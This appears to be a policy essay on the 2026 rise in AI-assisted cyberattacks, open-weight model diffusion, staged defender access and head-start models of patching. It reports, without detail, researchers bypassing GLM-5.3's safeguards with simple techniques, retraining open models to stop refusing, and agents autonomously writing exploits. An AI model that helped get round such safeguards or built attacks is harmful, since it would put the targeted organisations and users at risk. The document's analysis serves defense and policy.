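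On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and carry out a break-in with little human help. Developers built these programs for security testers, but attackers now run them with cheap open models or buy illegally resold access to better ones. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The agency gave no figures, so its statement doesn't show how large the increase was.

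### Why attacks rose

Most of what the NCSC saw falls outside the zero-day model. The agency says in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) that none of the weaknesses were new and that the AI tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The tools were just faster, cheaper and more thorough, and could find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface in minutes. In the zero-day model, attacks like these fail at any level of effort because the defender already knows about the weakness.

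A better explanation is that attacks on old weaknesses now take less effort, which makes more targets worth an attacker's trouble. CrowdStrike, a security company, described an attacker who asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw in how the organization's system handled database queries. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a framework that needs no human input to attack flaws that already have patches.

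The record number of patches may have helped these attackers, since each patch shows where a flaw was. A defensive AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and in February attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure. But such cases were rare in the first half of the year, when VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity said he had so far seen more advantage for defenders than attackers. VulnCheck's data ends before the autumn, so it can't show what caused the later rise.

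Scaling would favor offense only if attackers gained from flaws that defenders haven't found, and there is some evidence that they do. Google's zero-day count went up, and in October attackers exploited two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers, several days before patches existed. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The NCSC's sample may miss other cases, because agentic attacks are easy to detect, while a spy with a good zero-day tries to avoid detection. Still, the zero-day increase began well before September and is much smaller than the jump in Japan's breach reports.

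AI's role in the rise is also uncertain. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 found AI use in just 8 percent of the incidents it tracked from July to September. Investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, and the period ended just before the worst of the Japanese breaches.

#### Whether the rise is temporary

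If the problem is that defenders are behind, attacks should succeed less often as organizations catch up. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. The NCSC says that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Organizations can also run the attackers' frameworks on their own networks and find many of the same weaknesses first.

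This account is compatible with attacks becoming cheaper. Cheaper attacks would explain why the rise started, while the speed of repair determines how long it lasts. Chismon's argument that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers suggests that the rise may last a while. An organization that keeps adding services and misplacing keys will also keep creating new weaknesses for cheap attacks to find.

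The victims' security records could help separate these explanations. If well-run organizations that patch within days mostly avoid breaches, the problem is old vulnerabilities and slow patching. If they are breached about as often as everyone else, attackers probably have a growing supply of zero-days. Repeating the comparison a year later would show whether the slower organizations are catching up.

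### Which side of the curve software is on

Different kinds of software may be at different points on the curve relating investment to the offense-defense balance. In 2025, browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the 90 zero-days Google counted, a historic low, while business software and equipment accounted for a record 43. Charrier and colleagues take the browser figure as a sign that years of hardening have worked, but acknowledge that attackers may have become better at hiding.

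Firefox still contained hundreds of undiscovered flaws in 2025, as Mozilla's searches with Claude showed the following year. Attackers therefore had plenty of browser flaws to find, but probably few that were worth the effort, because a sandbox makes most of them useless on their own. This weakens the case for putting browsers on the falling side and business equipment on the rising side.

Browsers could now provide a better test. Mozilla has since fixed those flaws, and attackers are getting access to models like the ones it used. If zero-day attacks on browsers stay rare through 2027 even though attackers search much harder for flaws, that would be the best evidence so far of the falling side of the curve. The test is only fair if browser makers don't add a major new layer of protection in the meantime, since that layer, rather than defenders' search for flaws, could be what keeps attacks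 rare.

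## Whether defense can keep pace once AI tools spread

In the zero-day model, attacker and defender start searching on the same day. In 2026, some defenders started earlier because Anthropic gave them Claude Mythos Preview in April, months before anyone could download a model with similar capabilities. How well defenders do once such tools are everywhere depends partly on how long a head start like this lasts and how much they fix during it.

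### Why capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown modeled the spread of AI capabilities, or diffusion, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing power to train a model. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations, *fₕ*(*i*), and the training algorithm turns the operations into performance, *p*:

*p* = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*))

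As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the largest investors keep reaching new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

The cost of training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. If the cost of training a $100 million model fell at the same rate, someone could match it for $1 million after about three and a half years.

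Attackers don't have to wait that long, because some large developers release open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The head start ends when a second well-funded developer catches up and publishes its model's weights, which can happen years before a criminal gang could afford to train anything similar. It would also end if someone stole a model's weights.

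### When a lead protects other people

Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that the leading developers could use their better models to protect everyone else, for example by finding vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. To do this, these developers may need a government contract and legal permission to work inside sensitive networks.

Leading AI developers' advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can barely improve them. Near a ceiling, the leaders can still run more copies of their models than others can, but they can't count on having better ones.

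A limit on how good AI tools can get is less worrying in software than in some other fields. If everyone's tools can find every flaw in a program, a defender who has fixed them all doesn't need a better tool than the attacker's. Losing a lead in tools hurts defenders most in fields where attackers win when both sides have equally good tools, as may be true of pathogens. Even a large lead may not be enough there.

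### How far behind open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that they must break into step by step. The best open model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026. It matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on a simulated company network. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

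Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study that found open models lag the best models by 5.7 months. The study also found that the length of hacking task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle tasks about half as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate, which places Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count those months back from late October, to about the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Barry, Mantell and Stewart all work with the research organization Epoch AI, whose index of general capability shows open models only four months behind on average in 2026.

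An average lag is a poor guide to how soon open models will gain a particular capability. AISI cautioned in its analysis that open models might not match the jump that Mythos Preview had made. In July, a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, found that the open model Kimi K3 had not matched it (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3 came out in August, and Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could, like Mythos Preview, build complete exploits on its own. By that measure, the first users of Mythos Preview had a head start of about four months.

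Fasano and colleagues also got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but AISI likewise met little resistance from the open models it tested. Anyone with a model's weights can often train it to stop refusing. Open models are also cheap to run. One long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

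Leading developers have meanwhile built more capable models, as the performance effect predicts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

### A head start in the zero-day model

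Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds ten a month, and the defender fixes whatever it finds at once. The defender starts *L* months before the attacker. After *t* months the defender has found 10*t* flaws and the attacker 10(*t* − *L*). Until the defender finishes in month ten, the attacker can expect

usable flaws = (*t* − *L*) × (10 − *t*)

This peaks at (10 − *L*)²/4, halfway between the attacker's start and month ten. The last column adds up the attacker's opportunities over time, counting one flaw that stays usable for one month as one flaw-month. The calculations in this section extend Garfinkel and Dafoe's model and do not appear in their paper.

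| Head start | Peak of usable flaws | Month of the peak | Total flaw-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | 167 |
| 3 months | 12 | 6.5 | 57 |
| 6 months | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Whether defense can keep pace depends on how much of the search the defender finishes before the attacker begins. If both sides search twice as fast, the defender can cover as much in a three-month head start as it previously could in six months.

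If the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds, the number of usable flaws climbs to 50 and stays there. A six-month head start moves the date it reaches 50 from month ten to month 16, which delays the harm but doesn't prevent it.

A defender that eventually fixes every flaw, but slowly, is much better off. If it fixes five flaws a month, the number of usable flaws peaks at 50 with no head start and at about 25 with a six-month head start. Either way, none are left by month 20. In this example, the six-month head start reduces the peak about as much as doubling the speed of repair.

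Defenders didn't all get the same head start in 2026. About 50 organizations could use Mythos Preview from April, and Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reports that Anthropic was adding about 150 more. If the second group started in June and attackers got GLM-5.3 in August, the first group had a lead of roughly four months and the second roughly two. On the numbers above, usable flaws would peak at 9 for an organization in the first group, 16 for one in the second, and 36 for one that started two months after the attackers. These figures assume each organization has its own separate software, but a fix in a shared product also helps customers who had no access to Mythos Preview.

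Each new generation of closed models gives defenders another head start, but it can also reveal flaws that earlier models missed. If a generation makes 100 more flaws detectable and defenders fix half, the other 50 eventually add to the unfixed flaws left from the previous generation. Repeated head starts therefore don't stop unfixed flaws from accumulating if defenders fix only a small share of them.

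### Giving defenders access first

Withers argues that neither side's advantage is predetermined, and that decisions about AI research, development and deployment can shape it. For example, a developer can stage access by giving vetted users a capability before everyone else, which creates the head start *L*.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers that the company introduced in October. Each loosens the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models by a different amount.

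| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
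| Target time for review | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The US government takes part in reviews for the top tier of Anthropic's program for vetted cyber teams. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how safeguards differed by access level in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users outside the program, 46 for users with Defense Access and none for users with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

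An independent researcher or a volunteer maintainer can get only the lowest tier of access. That may be enough to find and confirm a flaw, which is most of what the zero-day model requires. But someone who wants to try a full attack on their own system could do more with GLM-5.3 than with a more capable model that refuses to help.

Many trailing-edge organizations have nobody who would think of applying. Their best hope is a security firm that uses the models for them. Anthropic allows this but approves each service separately, and it doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model directly.

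Wider access also increases the risk that attackers get in early. Criminals already buy illegally resold access to closed models, and an approved account is worth more to them than an ordinary one. The program therefore requires short-lived credentials and usually lets Anthropic keep records of what users do. If those measures fail, *L* is zero for anyone with a stolen account.

### Adaptation buffers

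In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". The buffer resembles *L*, but it starts as soon as people can clearly foresee the capability, even if no defender has the tool yet. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier.

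Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed keeping such capabilities from malicious actors by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. Toner's objection follows from the access effect. A government concerned only with the most advanced models at any given time can watch a few enormous computing clusters, but keeping one fixed capability out of reach, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, means watching smaller and smaller actors as the cost falls. It would be like controlling nuclear weapons if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until governments had to scrutinize anyone with a large enough plot of land.

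Many of the measures Toner proposes for the buffer need no advanced AI. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. Toner doesn't promise that this would be enough. The buffer could be too short, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the model, such a technique would cut *L* to zero without a new release that anyone could delay.

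Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to sort such measures. They describe a chain that runs from the development of a capability through its diffusion, its use and an initial harm to the wider impact. Staged access and limits on open weights act on diffusion. What they call adaptation takes diffusion as given and acts on the later links:

- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers. It lowers the attacker's investment, *A*.
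- **Defense** makes an attack less likely to succeed. It raises the defender's investment, *D*, or the share of flaws it fixes, *r*.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterward, as backup power does for a hospital.

The zero-day model leaves out remedies because it counts usable flaws rather than the harm they do, but this gap is no reason to neglect remedies in policy. If a hospital can restore its records within an hour, a gang that encrypts them has little to demand a ransom for. Remedies also work against flaws that nobody will ever fix.

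Adaptation is often slow, though. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. By comparison, the buffer for hacking tools is currently about half a year.

### Paying for fixes

Money for patching raises *r*, or at least speeds up repair, so it addresses the problem that a head start can't solve. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The money comes as credits for using Claude, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

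Credits can pay for drafting and testing patches, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing them, which is often the scarce resource. In a hypothetical example from Pesoli and colleagues, checking and fixing each real flaw cost $1,000 in people's time. At that rate, $35 million in cash would pay for 35,000 fixes. Anthropic also supports Alpha-Omega, a project that addresses the shortage of time more directly by helping maintainers process and sort bug reports.

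Making software companies liable for breaches affects the same term, because neglect becomes expensive. It could also lower *N*, the number of flaws in new programs, by giving companies more reason to check their code before release. But lawmakers would need years to pass such a law and courts would need longer to apply it, so it can do little about the flaws that current models are finding.

Attackers can also be liable if investigators can identify them. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity, which could help investigators trace the harm. That would lower *A* for attackers who rent computing power, but not for those who run an open model on their own machines.

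### Limits on open weights

Delaying the release of open weights lengthens *L* for every defender, including those who never apply for special access. The best argument for delay is that a government can end it if it proves too long, but can't undo a release that came too early. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once others have copies of the weights.

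However, a limit binds only the developers it covers. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, are all Chinese companies, so an American or British rule would not by itself have delayed GLM-5.3. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear controls took an international treaty and inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

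Both objections are stronger against a permanent ban than against a short delay. Very few developers can afford to train a model near the frontier, and it takes years for the cost to fall within reach of small groups. A delay of six months or a year would need the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies, though in at least two rival countries. Toner supports this kind of delay. Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, also supports it in a way. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he calls it a "total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones can do.

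### The case for open models

Open models can raise *D* for defenders outside the staged programs. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that they give defenders the same class of capabilities that attackers can use, and that a few well-funded organizations would otherwise keep those capabilities to themselves. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in their use. But a hospital can run such a model without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier can block a legitimate request or discontinue the model. In The Batch's *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng cites an accidental attack on Hugging Face as a clear example of open models making defense easier.

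Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who led work on AI security at Meta, argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that strict release rules also hold back the startups and independent researchers who build tools for defenders. An interview with Saxe in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* covers why AI has so far favored defenders and how governments will turn open models into "billion-dollar cyber weapons" by training them further.

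In the zero-day model, this argument depends on who would have the tool without an open release, and when. If the attacker will get a strong tool regardless and the defender has none, the attacker ends up with all 100 flaws. An open release that gives both sides the tool on the same day is then much better, because usable flaws peak at 25 and fall to zero, provided the defender fixes what it finds. But if the defender would otherwise have had six months to search with the tool before the attacker got it, the same release raises the peak from 4 to 25.

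Events since August haven't settled which case is closer to the truth. A few weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been an open model in April. In Lambert's view, attacks would have accelerated without a sudden change in risk. A run of critical flaws in widely used software such as GitLab followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is "nervous about it", and concedes that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting any. The rise in attacks so far is consistent with the acceleration Lambert described, but it can't show what would have happened in April, when defenders had fixed far fewer flaws.

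### How fast to cross the middle

If OD-scaling is right, the danger lies at intermediate levels of investment, and some people infer that defenders should move past them as quickly as possible. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that guardrails fail against anyone who controls an open-weight model or develops their own offensive tools. They want defenders to have AI agents that can attack, so that defenders find weaknesses first.

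Others would rather slow the spread of these tools until patching catches up. Anthropic warned in May about an "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly, and it was holding its strongest model back from general release at the time. Pilz, Heim and Brown urge developers to be careful about speeding up the spread of AI capabilities, because society can use the time before a capability spreads to prepare.

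Both sides want defenders to search for flaws and repair them faster, but they disagree about when attackers should be able to search faster too. The next table returns to the program with 100 flaws, all of which the defender eventually fixes.

| Flaws each side finds per month | Flaws the defender fixes per month | Peak with no head start | Peak with a six-month head start | Month when none are left |
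|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 75 | 45 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 50 | 8 | 10 |

When only the search speeds up, the peak rises and the dangerous period lasts just as long. When repair speeds up equally, the peak without a head start stays the same, but the dangerous period lasts half as long. Trying to get through that period quickly is therefore good advice for a defender whose repairs can keep up, such as a company that patches its own servers, but bad advice for an overloaded volunteer project if it means giving attackers the same tools sooner.

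"Fixed" in the table has to mean that users have the update. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox fixes before it ships them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 studied those fixes and, for $1,000 of computing, built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who merely visited a malicious website. The researchers compromised six recent Firefox releases this way. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to lure people to such a site. But Mozilla repairs flaws faster than almost anyone, and the delay before users received its updates was still long enough to exploit.

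Even if the spread of AI tools is delayed, repairs may never catch up. Some devices get no updates at all, and a delay only postpones the harm if nobody uses the time to fix anything. The case for delay is strongest when there is a specific task to finish in that time, such as clearing the backlog of serious flaws in the most widely used open-source programs.

Attackers can use an open model against any software, however poorly maintained. A release date that suits a cloud provider is therefore too early for a hospital with old equipment, and the hospital suffers most of the resulting harm. Delaying the open release by six months does little harm to a cloud provider that already has staged access, but it does more to a small security team without that access. The case for delay is therefore weaker when staged programs reach fewer defenders.
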